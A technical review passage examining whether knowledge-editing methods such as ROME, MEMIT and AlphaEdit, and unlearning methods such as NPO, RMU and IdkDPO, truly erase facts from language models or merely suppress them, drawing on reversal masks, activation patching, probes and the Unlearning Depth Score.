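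AlphaEdit adds a projection to MEMIT's calculation that confines the change to the null space of the protected keys, meaning that the change multiplied by any of those keys gives zero. The toy edit happens to have this property for Ramsay, whose value did not move, whereas ROME and MEMIT normally only keep such disturbances small. The benefit appears as edits accumulate. In one comparison in *AlphaEdit* (2024), the new answer was more probable than the original for 98.9 percent of edited facts with AlphaEdit and 65.7 percent with MEMIT. The projection protects other facts from the edit but does nothing extra to remove the original answer.

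### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues tested whether edits of different facts depend on the same weights. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits to facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true answers with false replacements. Each edit produced its own edited matrix. They then trained a single mask of ones and zeros to apply to all of these matrices. A zero deletes the weight at that position without restoring the original weight.

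The training objective rewarded a higher probability for the original answer than for the new one, penalised masks that deleted more than a tenth of the weights, and kept the masked model's predictions close to the unedited model's. Holmov and colleagues then applied the mask to 1,700 edits that weren't used to train it. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once for training and another 1,000 for testing, and masked only one of the edited layers.

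| Method | Model | Weights deleted in the masked layer | Unseen edits where the original answer beats the new one | Unseen edits where the top word matches the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
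| MEMIT | Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the original answer won in at most 7.2 percent of cases, and in most settings almost never. When Holmov and colleagues also switched the mask on while ROME was computing new edits in GPT-2 XL, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that edits need the weights the mask deletes, although more than a third of the edits succeeded without them. They compared masked editing with ordinary editing, but a random mask of the same size would have been a useful addition, since deleting any tenth of the layer that ROME writes to might hinder it.

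### The role of attention in later layers

To explain how one edited layer can outweigh all the others, Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each layer adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer added 4.55 to the new answer's score, while the same layer in the unedited model had added 0.13 to the original answer's score. Attention layers further up then added much more than usual. In LLaMA-3.2, the increase at the edited layer was modest, and the surge came later, in the attention of layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these surges in both models. The MLP layers above the edit behaved much as before, which Holmov and colleagues take as a sign that these layers still process the original fact. They call the surge over-attention and argue that it is how edits work. In their account, attention heads pick up the amplified signal, and the original fact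 does not reach the output.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, had already found something similar while studying a side effect of editing. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, GPT-J (an older model with six billion weights) tends to answer "New York" when asked the tower's colour. Before editing, the model ranked the true answer above the edited one in 80 percent of questions about the subject's other properties. That figure fell to 12 percent after ROME and 17 percent after MEMIT. The more an edit shifted the heads' attention, the more probable the wrong answer became, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 on two kinds of test.

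They then ran the edited model with its attention weights in ten consecutive layers replaced by those of the unedited model. The right answer became 29 percent more probable on one test and more than eight times as probable on the other. Attention weights determine how much a head draws from each position in the text, but the information at those positions still came from the edited model. This is good evidence that the edit suppressed other facts about the subject without erasing them, but it only covers facts the edit did not target.

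The case is weaker for the targeted fact. Holmov and colleagues measured how much attention layers add to an answer's score. That amount can rise because heads attend more to Curie's name or because the vector at that position is larger. The mask acts in the edited layer, so any successful reversal would remove the surge in later layers, whether the surge caused the new answer or resulted from the same signal. MLP layers can also behave normally without retrieving "radium". A more direct test would restore only the original attention weights, as Wang and colleagues did, and check whether "radium" comes back.

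### Does reversing an edit show that the fact was suppressed?

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress knowledge rather than overwrite it. But they trained the mask to bring back original answers, so it may have learned to supply them itself. Although it can't have memorised the answers to facts it never saw, the test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, such as a person's native language, and the 1,700 test edits have only 204 distinct true answers between them. A mask could do well by favouring answers that are common for each relation.

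In an appendix, Holmov and colleagues tested the mask on 1,000 edits from ten other relations. In GPT-2 XL, the original answer scored higher in 77 percent of cases, close to the earlier 82 percent, which is hard to explain by relation-specific guessing. In LLaMA-3.2, it scored higher in 59 percent, down from 79 percent. Because the score only compares two answers, random guessing could reach about 50 percent.

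Baser and colleagues applied masks of this kind to unedited models. Recall fell in 14 of 15 combinations of model and editing method, which suggests that the masks don't work by promoting true answers in general. Their own learned prefix raised recall in all 15, for example from 33 percent to between 52 and 62 percent in GPT-J. The prefix therefore does more than undo an edit, and its recovery rates overstate what the edit had hidden. They also tested the mask on AlphaEdit, a method that Holmov and colleagues had left for later work. The mask restored the unedited model's top word for 71 to 78 percent of facts in three models.

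The strongest answer to the worry about training is a method that requires no training. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed ROME edits using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. A ROME edit adds a large rank-one piece, so it should appear among the largest pieces of the edited matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98). Deleting that piece restored the model's original output for 87 percent of edits, and deleting the 11 largest restored it for 94 percent. The best results were 80 percent in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and 63 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. The method uses neither the original weights nor any information about the fact.

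The deletion also removes edits more reliably than it restores the original answers. With 15 pieces deleted, Llama 3 still gave the new answer in 6 percent of cases and returned to the original in 80 percent. In the remaining cases, about one in seven, it gave neither. Youssef and colleagues don't establish why. The edit may have destroyed something, or the deletion may have removed useful pieces of the original matrix.

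CounterFact contains facts that the models never learned well, which affects how to interpret both reversal scores. On the mostly CounterFact sample that Wang and colleagues used, unedited GPT-J gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 21 percent of cases. If GPT-2 XL is similar, the 82 percent in the table is about what an unedited model would score, and the mask may even tip some comparisons towards true answers that the model did not originally favour. Matching the unedited model's top word is a stricter test of whether old behaviour has returned, but that word may not be the true answer. On average, unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a probability of only 0.045. In LLaMA-3.2 the average was about 0.00002, and even the new answer reached only 0.0002 after editing, so the comparison for that model is between two words it was very unlikely to produce.

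A deeper difficulty is that reversing an edit doesn't show that the edited model still represented the original fact. Subtracting ROME's update exactly would restore the original model and all its answers, even if the edited model had carried no trace of radium while running. The closer a method comes to subtracting the update, the less we can learn about the edited model from its success, and deleting a piece almost identical to the edit comes very close. The mask is less like a plain subtraction. Only 18 percent of the weights it deletes are among those that ROME changed most, and masked GPT-2 XL has a perplexity of 25.7, compared with 17.8 for the original. The masked model differs from both the original and the edited model, so its answers are only indirect evidence about the edited one.

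In the toy example, a mask can reverse the edit even though the edited matrix has completely lost the association between Curie and radium. The matrix has rows (0, 0) and (3, 2), and it returns nothing in favour of radium for Curie. A mask that deletes the 3 makes it return (0, 0) for her, and the other layer's (1, 0) then makes the model output "radium". A successful mask therefore shows that the fact survives somewhere in the weights, which is expected because ROME changes one matrix in one of 48 layers.

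The mask's generalisation to unseen edits is evidence about how edits are built, not about whether they erase the original fact. ROME writes every edit into the same layer, with the same estimate of C and the same objective, so some shared structure was likely. Holmov and colleagues show that this structure is compact and that edits depend on it heavily. The mask can't test whether the edited model's activations contain "radium" while the edit is in force, because it works by changing those activations. Activation patching from the edited model into the original one could test this. Their measurements of the unmasked model come closer to testing it, but they trace scores for words, not the association itself.

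### When the original answer comes back by itself

Some prompts bring the original answer back without any change to the weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the original one when a certain text comes first. They used three kinds of prefix:

- a summary, at most three sentences long, of the Wikipedia article on the original answer
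- the original answer repeated several times
- a question that contains the subject and the original answer, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before a prompt about who the president is.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlphaEdit, ROME and MEMIT all scored 100 percent on the usual measure of success, but the Wikipedia summary brought back the original answer for 73 percent of AlphaEdit's edits, 55 percent of ROME's and 53 percent of MEMIT's. It did the same for 70 percent of edits made with PMET, a relative of MEMIT. Repeating the answer brought it back for 68 percent of AlphaEdit's edits, 62 percent of ROME's and 40 percent of MEMIT's. The question did so for 35 to 38 percent of edits across AlphaEdit, ROME and MEMIT.

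These rates don't measure how often edits are superficial in general, because the test set contains only facts already known to revert under at least one method. Xie and colleagues edited models with ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND, tried the prefixes, and kept the cases in which the original answer came back. The rates are more useful for comparing methods and for showing that AlphaEdit, which wasn't used to select the cases, is vulnerable to the same problem.

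To find out how the original answer returns, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without the prefix and copied residual-stream vectors from the run with the prefix into the run without it. In the earlier layers, copying the vector at the subject's last token mainly weakened the new answer. In the later layers, copying the vector at the end of the prompt made the original answer overtake the new one. Using the logit lens, they found attention heads in those later layers whose output favoured the original answer. When they switched these heads off, the average probability of the original answer in Llama 3 with ROME edits fell from 57 to 36 percent, and that of the new answer rose from 16 to 21 percent. The heads contribute to the reversion, but the original answer usually stayed ahead even without them.

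Xie and colleagues say that these heads "encapsulate" the original knowledge, but all three prefixes name the original answer, so the heads may only be copying "Joe Biden" from a few words earlier. They also find that a few directions in each head's output matrix account for the original answer. Copying would explain this equally well, because a head that copies a name also has to output it. A prefix about a third person would help to separate the explanations. If the edited model then named that person just as often, the reversion would show only how easily a nearby name changes the model's answer, not whether the model still stores the original fact. If only the true answer had this effect, the prefix would more plausibly be reviving a stored fact.

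Holmov and colleagues describe late attention as carrying the edit, while Xie and colleagues describe it as bringing back the original answer. These accounts are compatible if late heads mostly pass on whatever stands out in the text before them. With a plain prompt, that is the amplified signal at Curie's name, but when a prefix is added, the name of the original answer competes with that signal. If this explanation is right, neither result shows that the heads store the fact.

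Xie and colleagues used the logit lens to rank the original and new answers at the subject's last token, where ROME writes its edit. In the earlier layers the original answer always ranked below the new one, even when the prefix had weakened the new one. They conclude that hardly any of the original knowledge builds up there, which counts against the idea that the original fact remains intact at the site of the edit. This would follow from the algebra if the edit overwrites the association at that site and the fact survives elsewhere. But the logit lens is least reliable in early layers, so it may have missed the fact.

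### Why a trace of editing is not a mark of falsehood

Edited facts look different from unedited ones inside the model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes classifiers that learn to tell them apart in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. The researchers gave each edited model a reworded prompt that stopped just before the answer. They recorded the last layer's vector at the final token and the probabilities of the thousand most likely next words, then trained a simple classifier on 126 examples.

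The classifier's F1 score combines the share of edits it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 100, and guessing here gives about 50. The classifier scored between 91 and 98 for ROME and between 74 and 89 for MEMIT. It scored 46 to 50 on the same facts in an unedited model, so the difference came from the editing. In GPT-J, using the last-layer vector alone, it scored 86 to 97 for ROME but only 65 to 80 for MEMIT.

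This doesn't show that the model distinguishes false answers from true ones, because the classifier was trained on the labels "edited" and "unedited" and could have learned from any trace that editing leaves. The researchers attribute the difference to the model's high confidence in edited facts. This fits what Holmov and colleagues measured in GPT-2 XL, where the average probability of the answer rose from 0.045 for the original to 0.87 for the ROME edit. In GPT-J, the word probabilities alone identified ROME edits about as well as the vector did. ROME produces this unusual certainty because it searches for whatever vector makes the new answer likely, and the same would presumably happen if the new answer were true.

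The timing of the measurement supports the same conclusion. The classifier reads the model's state at the end of the prompt, when the model is about to produce an answer with high confidence but has no complete claim to judge. As with truth probes, this could be checked by installing true facts with the same method and seeing whether the classifier flags those too.

### Have researchers applied truth probes to these edits?

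A truth probe bears more directly on the question because it classifies whole statements. Slocum and colleagues included AlphaEdit in their study of SDF and list linear probes among the tests they used to compare the methods. In an unusual use of AlphaEdit, they split the long world descriptions they had written for SDF into single-sentence claims and installed those in Llama 3.3 70B. They judged that AlphaEdit performed poorly overall, often installing one aspect of a claim without a coherent belief around it. Results from installing many related claims don't carry over directly to a single edit about one person. There seem to be no published truth-probe results for single-fact edits with ROME or MEMIT.

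ROME's change takes effect whenever the model finishes reading "Marie Curie", so the vector for any statement about her will contain the amplified signal. In such a test, researchers would therefore need to check the probe on other claims about Curie that the edit should have left alone, such as her birth in Warsaw, as well as on unrelated facts.

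## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only keep it out of the output?

Unlearning usually leaves some of the target knowledge in the model's activations, and the amount varies widely between methods. Lee and colleagues scored removal from 0, where the fact is intact, to 1, where it is as absent as in a model that never learned it. Eight methods scored between 0.25 and 0.87. Unlearning could in principle remove a fact more thoroughly than a ROME edit, because most methods can adjust weights throughout the network. But nearly all of their training objectives target only the model's output, so any change to its internal representation of a fact is a side effect.

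### What the methods train

Methods differ mainly in their loss, the number that training tries to reduce. In ordinary training, the loss L is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. Gradient ascent raises L on the forget set. Nothing limits how far L can rise, so the model eventually breaks down on other text too. GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set, which is the rest of the data, with a number α to set the balance:

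loss = −L(forget set) + α · L(retain set)

NPO, short for negative preference optimisation, keeps the retain term and replaces the forget term with

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p / p₀))

where p is the probability that the model now gives to the forget-set answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and σ is the same function as in the truth probe. Differentiating this expression shows that NPO pushes log p down with 2σ(β · log(p / p₀)) times the force of gradient ascent. The factor is 1 at the start, when p = p₀. With β = 0.1, the value in Lee and colleagues' experiments, it falls to 0.54 once log p has dropped by 10 and to 0.01 once it has dropped by 50. So NPO eases off when an answer has become very unlikely, while gradient ascent carries on. SimNPO removes the comparison with p₀ and averages log p over the length of the answer.

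Other methods train the model to produce a different output. IdkNLL trains it to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know". IdkDPO pairs "I don't know" with the original answer and trains the model to prefer "I don't know". AltPO does the same with a plausible alternative answer in place of "I don't know". UNDIAL subtracts a fixed amount from the true token's logit in the output of a frozen copy of the original model, then trains the model to match the result.

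RMU is the only one of the eight methods that sets a target for the activations. At a chosen layer, it pushes the residual stream for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and holds the residual stream for retain-set text near its original value. It changes weights only in that layer and the two below it. The layers below these three are unchanged, so they still compute whatever they did about the forget set.

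The other seven losses depend only on output probabilities. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can stop information from reaching its output and still keep it in the last hidden vector. Suppose moving this vector in a certain direction adds the same amount to every token's logit. Logits of 5 and 2 might become 8 and 5, which gives the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. The vector can then store a fact along that direction without affecting the output. Output tests therefore cannot rule out retention, but experiments are needed to find out whether training leads models into such a state.

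### Earlier signs of remaining knowledge

Lee and colleagues summarise several earlier studies that found knowledge remaining inside unlearned models. Patil and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to decode supposedly erased knowledge from middle layers. Lynch and colleagues (2024) trained probes on hidden states and detected knowledge that output measures had missed. Guo and colleagues (2025) located the circuits that recall facts, then confirmed with trained probes that knowledge remained.

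An MLP layer outputs a sum of value vectors, the columns of its second matrix, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the prompt. Hong and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning by fine-tuning changed the coefficients in the final layers but left the value vectors unchanged. Hong and colleagues (2025) translated value vectors into words and still found traces of the target knowledge. This is evidence that the weights keep the knowledge. But if a value vector's coefficient is near zero, the vector adds almost nothing to the activations, and the knowledge would be recoverable without being present while the model answers.

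### How the Unlearning Depth Score works

These studies used different methods and had no common scale, so Lee and colleagues designed one. Their Unlearning Depth Score uses activation patching and needs no trained probe. It compares the retain model with the full model, which was trained on all the data, and with the unlearned model made from the full model. The facts come from TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. The forget set contains 400 pairs about 20 of these authors.

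The researchers split each answer into an opening and an entity, the part that states the fact. For example, in the answer that an author "predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction", the entity is "historical fiction". They feed the whole text to the models and record the log-probability that the full model assigns to each token of the entity. Because a model predicts each token from the residual stream at the previous position, they patch the positions just before each entity token.

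The first stage copies the retain model's residual stream into the full model at one layer and runs the full model's remaining layers. Δ₁ is the average fall in log-probability per entity token. A large fall means that the retain model's vector lacks something the full model's own vector held about the fact. In the lowest layers the fall is tiny, presumably because the full model can still retrieve the fact from the question, which the patch leaves unchanged. The score therefore uses only layers where Δ₁ exceeds 0.05.

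The second stage repeats this with the unlearned model in place of the retain model, which gives Δ₂. If Δ₂ is close to zero, the full model can still get the answer from the unlearned model's vector. If Δ₂ equals Δ₁, that vector is no more use than one from a model that never learned the fact. The layer erasure ratio is Δ₂ / Δ₁, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The score for a fact is a weighted average of these ratios:

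score = Σ(Δ₁ × ratio) / ΣΔ₁

Layers that hold more of the fact count for more. The score for a model is the average over all facts.

### A worked example

For one model unlearned with IdkDPO, Lee and colleagues compared their score with a logit-lens version on the entity "historical fiction". The lens version uses the same formula but decodes every vector directly with the full model's output matrix. These are the layers for which they give figures:

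| Layer | Patching Δ₁ | Patching Δ₂ | Ratio | Lens Δ₁ | Lens Δ₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | not used | not used | – | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

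When Δ₂ lies between 0 and Δ₁, multiplying Δ₁ by the ratio gives Δ₂. For patching, the numerator is therefore 0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436 = 0.862, and the denominator is 4.249. The score is 0.862 / 4.249, or about 0.20, close to the 0.209 that Lee and colleagues report for all layers. By this measure, most of the fact is still there. The same calculation for the lens gives 4.549 / 5.951, or about 0.76, against 0.801 for all layers, which would mean that most of the fact is gone.

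The two measures disagree at layer 13. With the retain model's vector in place, the probability of an entity token fell to about 27 percent of its earlier value (e to the power −1.299). With the unlearned model's vector, it fell only to about 74 percent. But when the lens decoded the same vectors directly, the unlearned model's vector gave less support to "historical fiction" than the retain model's. Erasure alone should not make a vector support a fact less than one from a model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues suggest that unlearning shifted the vectors, so that the fixed output matrix decodes them incorrectly while the full model's later layers can still process them. At layer 15, the last one, the two measures agree exactly because no later layers remain.

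This unlearning may have been shallow, because even at the last layer, the unlearned model's vector supported "historical fiction" much better than the retain model's did. Training a model to say "I don't know" mainly changes how its reply begins, but this test starts partway through a reply, after "in the genre of". The training may therefore have blocked the fact only in replies the model starts itself.

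### Results for eight methods

To check that the score tracks knowledge, Lee and colleagues applied it to 30 models trained on data that included the forget set and 30 trained without it. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.927 for the logit lens and 0.947 for the best output measure. A score of 0.77 divided them best. The score also rose with the share of the forget set left out of a model's training data. When half was left out, models with one billion weights scored 0.496 and models with eight billion scored 0.455.

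They then made 150 unlearned versions of a Llama model with one billion weights, using eight methods at various settings. The table shows one model per method, chosen for its results on output tests of forgetting, privacy and general ability. The privacy column measures attacks that use output probabilities to infer whether a text was in the training data. A score of 1 means the attacks work as well on the unlearned model as on the retain model.

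| Method | What training does to the forget-set answer | Depth score | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | lowers the true token's logit by a fixed amount | 0.871 | 0.091 |
| AltPO | prefers a plausible alternative | 0.816 | 0.952 |
| SimNPO | lowers its probability, adjusted for length | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| IdkDPO | prefers "I don't know" | 0.686 | 0.757 |
| RMU | sends its activations towards a random vector | 0.667 | 0.711 |
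| NPO | lowers its probability with a fading push | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| GradDiff | lowers its probability without limit | 0.515 | 0.789 |
| IdkNLL | replaces it with "I don't know" | 0.251 | 0.000 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO are above 0.77, and UNDIAL's output probabilities differ sharply from the retain model's. The ranking also depends on the settings. When Lee and colleagues factored the depth score into their choice of settings, they picked an NPO model with a higher learning rate and a depth score 0.199 higher, which is enough to bring NPO level with AltPO.

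Within a single model, the score can depend heavily on the type of question. One IdkNLL model scored 0.076 overall, but 0.624 on yes/no questions and between 0.025 and 0.049 on every other type, including names, book titles and biographical details. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a negation of "yes", and so changes deeper layers, but not as a negation of a person's name. A simpler explanation could be the position of the answer. In their example of a yes/no question, "Yes" is the first word of the reply, where the model was trained to output "I don't know". A name usually comes after an opening such as "The author's full name is", which a model trained this way would rarely produce. Testing yes/no answers after a similar opening would help to decide between these explanations.

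### What the score cannot show

The full model does the decoding in both stages, and it has learned every fact in the forget set. A low score is therefore evidence that the unlearned model's activations contain a fact, but only indirect evidence that the unlearned model uses it.

A high score doesn't prove that the whole model has lost the fact, because the patches cover only the positions where the model predicts the entity. If unlearning stopped attention heads from carrying a fact from the author's name to the end of the sentence, the vectors there would lack the fact, and it would be scored as erased even if the vector at the name still held it. The cut-off at 1 also hides overshooting, in which a model ends up further from the fact than the retain model. For this reason, Lee and colleagues advise checking general ability alongside the score.

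The facts are also a special case, because they concern invented authors and the models learned them through fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. A real fact that appears in thousands of documents during the original training may be harder to remove. Lee and colleagues checked the score on models with up to eight billion weights, but all 150 unlearned models had one billion.

### What trained decoders recover

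Reisizadeh and colleagues used a different tool to look for remaining knowledge in larger models. At each layer, they trained a copy of the unlearned model's output matrix as a decoder, which produced forget-set answers from the hidden states. They trained it on 80 percent of the forget set and tested it on the rest. One question, from a set of news articles, was in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish (the correct answer is 2005). After NPO, a seven-billion-weight LLaMA 2 model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 produced 2005. After SimNPO, the model answered 2000, and the decoder again produced 2005.

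The decoders, which can write out full answers, recovered more from models unlearned with RMU than from those unlearned with the other methods, although RMU had looked effective on simpler tests. It had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology (31.2 percent, against 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO), and earlier linear probes had found little knowledge left in its middle layers. Low multiple-choice accuracy is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has been erased.

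Reisizadeh and colleagues compare unlearned models with the original model and with one another, but not with a retain model, which the Unlearning Depth Score uses as its baseline. A decoder trained on most of the forget set could learn to guess some of the remaining answers, and we would need to train the same decoder on a retain model to know how many. Part of what the decoders found was also still reaching the unlearned models' output. On questions about the news articles, the NPO model scored 41.3 after unlearning, down from 63.7 before.

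Ordinary language models also hold facts they fail to state. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public. Probes scored 84 percent on rare facts from those data, while the models' answers scored 54 percent. A gap between probe and answer scores after unlearning is therefore evidence of suppression only if it is wider than it was before.

Some probes detect something other than the knowledge they are meant to find. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a classifier to tell memorised texts, such as the opening of a software licence, from unmemorised paraphrases, and tested it on a memorised text left out of its training. In a tiny transformer, five unlearning methods left the classifier's accuracy at 100 percent, although four of them had stopped the model from reciting the text. A MEMIT edit had the same result. Accuracy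 was 92 percent even on a student model trained to imitate a teacher that had never memorised the texts, compared with 66 percent at the teacher's best layer.

But when Rupa and Andy removed the classifier's direction from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small public model, it still recited the texts almost as well. The classifier apparently detects a signal of familiarity that is separate from the content, so a model could lose a text and keep the signal. Their evidence from Pythia-70M after unlearning is also weak, because the classifier's accuracy after four standard methods was between 0.857 and 0.929, and none exceeded the 95th percentile for shuffled labels, which was 0.929.

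Their most useful finding is that when a probe's accuracy is far below chance, the information is still in the model. They trained the model to remove the difference that the classifier relied on, and a new classifier then got every test text wrong. Reversing its answers would make them all right, though an auditor who saw an accuracy of 0 might conclude that nothing was left. Erasure should bring accuracy down only to chance.

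### Behaviour changes before representations do

If unlearning changes a model's output before it changes the model's representations, whether it removes knowledge depends on when training stops. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, tracked both changes over time. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each hidden symbol has six interchangeable forms, then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six. The other three were absent from this text, but nothing penalised them.

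The share of deleted forms in the models' output quickly fell from half to almost zero. Luo and colleagues compared the models' hidden vectors for two texts that differed only in whether one symbol appeared in a kept or a deleted form. The vectors stayed nearly identical long after the models had stopped producing deleted forms, and they drifted apart only after orders of magnitude more training. In between, the models could still use deleted forms in a text to predict what came next. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the models were using knowledge they no longer expressed.

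The loss of behaviour and the loss of representations also responded differently to the learning rate, η, which sets the size of each update to the weights. If successive updates point the same way, the weights travel a distance of about ηt in t steps, so travelling a distance D takes about D/η steps. If the updates point in random directions, they partly cancel and the distance grows only as η√t, so travelling D takes about (D/η)² steps. Tripling the learning rate should therefore cut the number of steps to about a third in the first case and a ninth in the second. In the experiments, the loss of behaviour followed the first pattern and the loss of representations followed the second.

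Luo and colleagues conclude that the late decay of the representations is due to noise accumulating in the weights. As a further test, they changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing on tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations still decayed on the same schedule. A penalty for moving away from the original weights slowed the decay and could prevent it.

They found the same order of events in a small English–French model fine-tuned only on English. It stopped producing French well before the hundredth step, but its representation of French sentences deteriorated only after that. In two Qwen coding models trained to use particular formatting styles, this delay appeared only in some cases.

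None of these experiments used an unlearning method. Gradient ascent and NPO train directly against particular answers, which may change representations sooner than random drift does. If the two timescales carry over to unlearning, a short run would mainly suppress knowledge. A very long run might erase it, but would presumably wear away other unused knowledge too. The deeper score of the NPO model with the higher learning rate fits this account, although stronger suppression of the output would explain it equally well.

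A model can also stop stating facts that no one tried to remove. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned new facts one after another. When it could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact, a sentence stating that fact kept about 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training. In most of these failures, the model answered with the newest fact instead. The 69 percent figure applies to facts learned from repeated statements. With more varied training examples, only three facts were lost this way.

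### Telling erasure from damage

General damage affects measures of a model's activations as well as its answers. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used gradient ascent to carry out 100 unlearning requests in a row on Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights. They measured how far its activations moved along their two main directions of variation. The results were very different at two learning rates:

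| | Original model | Lower rate (5 × 10⁻⁶) | Higher rate (3 × 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the forget set after unlearning | 78.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy on the retain set after unlearning | 65.5 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Shift in activations on the forget set | 0 | 11.5 | 133.2 |
| Shift in activations on the retain set | 0 | 8.8 | 121.5 |
| Accuracy on the forget set after retraining on it | – | 80.0 | 2.1 |

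Both models had collapsed, judging by their output alone. At the lower rate, the activations had moved little and brief retraining restored everything, but at the higher rate the model could not be repaired. The activations moved almost as far on the retain set as on the forget set, so this measure shows how much damage a model has suffered but doesn't show whether a particular fact is gone.

Xu and colleagues found one case that looks more like targeted removal. They combined GradDiff with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy fell from 78.9 to 37.8 on the forget set and from 65.5 to 55.9 on the retain set, and retraining on retain-set data raised forget-set accuracy only to 46.9. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is justified because the retraining never used the forget set. In their main experiments, retraining on a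 tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with several retrained from scratch without one class of image. After a method called SCRUB, accuracy on that class was zero. The similarity between the unlearned model's activations and those of the retrained models was 0.517, compared with 0.800 between one retrained model and another. But the original classifier, before unlearning, scored 0.580. SCRUB had made the activations less like those of the retrained models, so the low similarity doesn't show that they still represent the class. In Lee and colleagues' tests on language models, the same similarity measure was poor at separating models trained on the forget set from models that weren't, with an AUROC of 0.648.

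Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore classes that a classifier had unlearned. They identified features in the original classifier that respond to one class, such as birds, and moved the same features in the unlearned classifier towards their original values. For most of the 12 unlearning methods they tested, the classifier recognised the class again, often with more than 80 percent accuracy. They conclude that these methods suppress the class rather than delete it.

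However, models retrained without the class behaved in the same way, with bird recognition rising from 0 to between 95.7 and 99.6 percent, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to earlier training on a much larger set of images. Because correctly retrained models also fail this test, failing it cannot show that an unlearning method has fallen short of retraining. The procedure also adds information of its own, because it takes feature values from the original model and amplifies the difference tenfold. One method, which resets whole layers, stayed at 0 percent throughout. It may have deleted the features, or the new layers may never have learned to respond to them.

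Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, argue that unlearning affects the structure of a model's knowledge. They measured how closely facts about Harry Potter and about US senators were entangled with other facts in four models. Before unlearning, the models recalled the more entangled facts more often (correlations between 0.39 and 0.51). After unlearning by gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other behaviour, the relationship reversed (correlations between −0.14 and −0.25). This is evidence against a uniform block on the output. But recall is a measure of output, and a block that spread from one fact to related ones could produce the same reversal.

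### Which methods hold up under internal tests?

The most direct approach is to train the model against a probe. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS, which extends NPO by training decoders at several layers to extract the forget set while training the model to make even the best decoder fail. After this training, the decoder at layer 28 produced nonsense on the question about the stag party. But as Rupa and Andy's reversed classifier shows, success against the kind of decoder used in training is a limited test. PARS had a smaller advantage against attacks not used in training. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each TOFU question, PARS had a leakage score of 73.7, compared with 75.9 for NPO and 84.3 for the original model.

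Other methods target a particular place or direction in the network. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that unlearning at a well-chosen layer cut recall of the forget set, measured with the logit lens, to 1.5 percent in English and 1.2 percent in Hindi. Changes at layer 30 barely affected recall, and changes at layer 2 also destroyed knowledge the model was supposed to keep. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) find the activation pattern linked to an entity, such as a person, suppress it, and train the model to make the suppression permanent. They report low internal activation of the target afterwards. Both results could overstate the removal. The logit lens also showed "historical fiction" as mostly erased when patching could still recover it, and other patterns may still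 carry the knowledge when the suppressed one shows low activation.

Another option is to train the model to match, on the forget set, the predictions it made before it learned that data. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), methods that did this produced predictions about twice as close to a retrained model's as those from gradient ascent and NPO, which made the forget set far less likely than a retrained model would. These methods require a saved copy of the earlier model or something equivalent, and the comparison covers only output.

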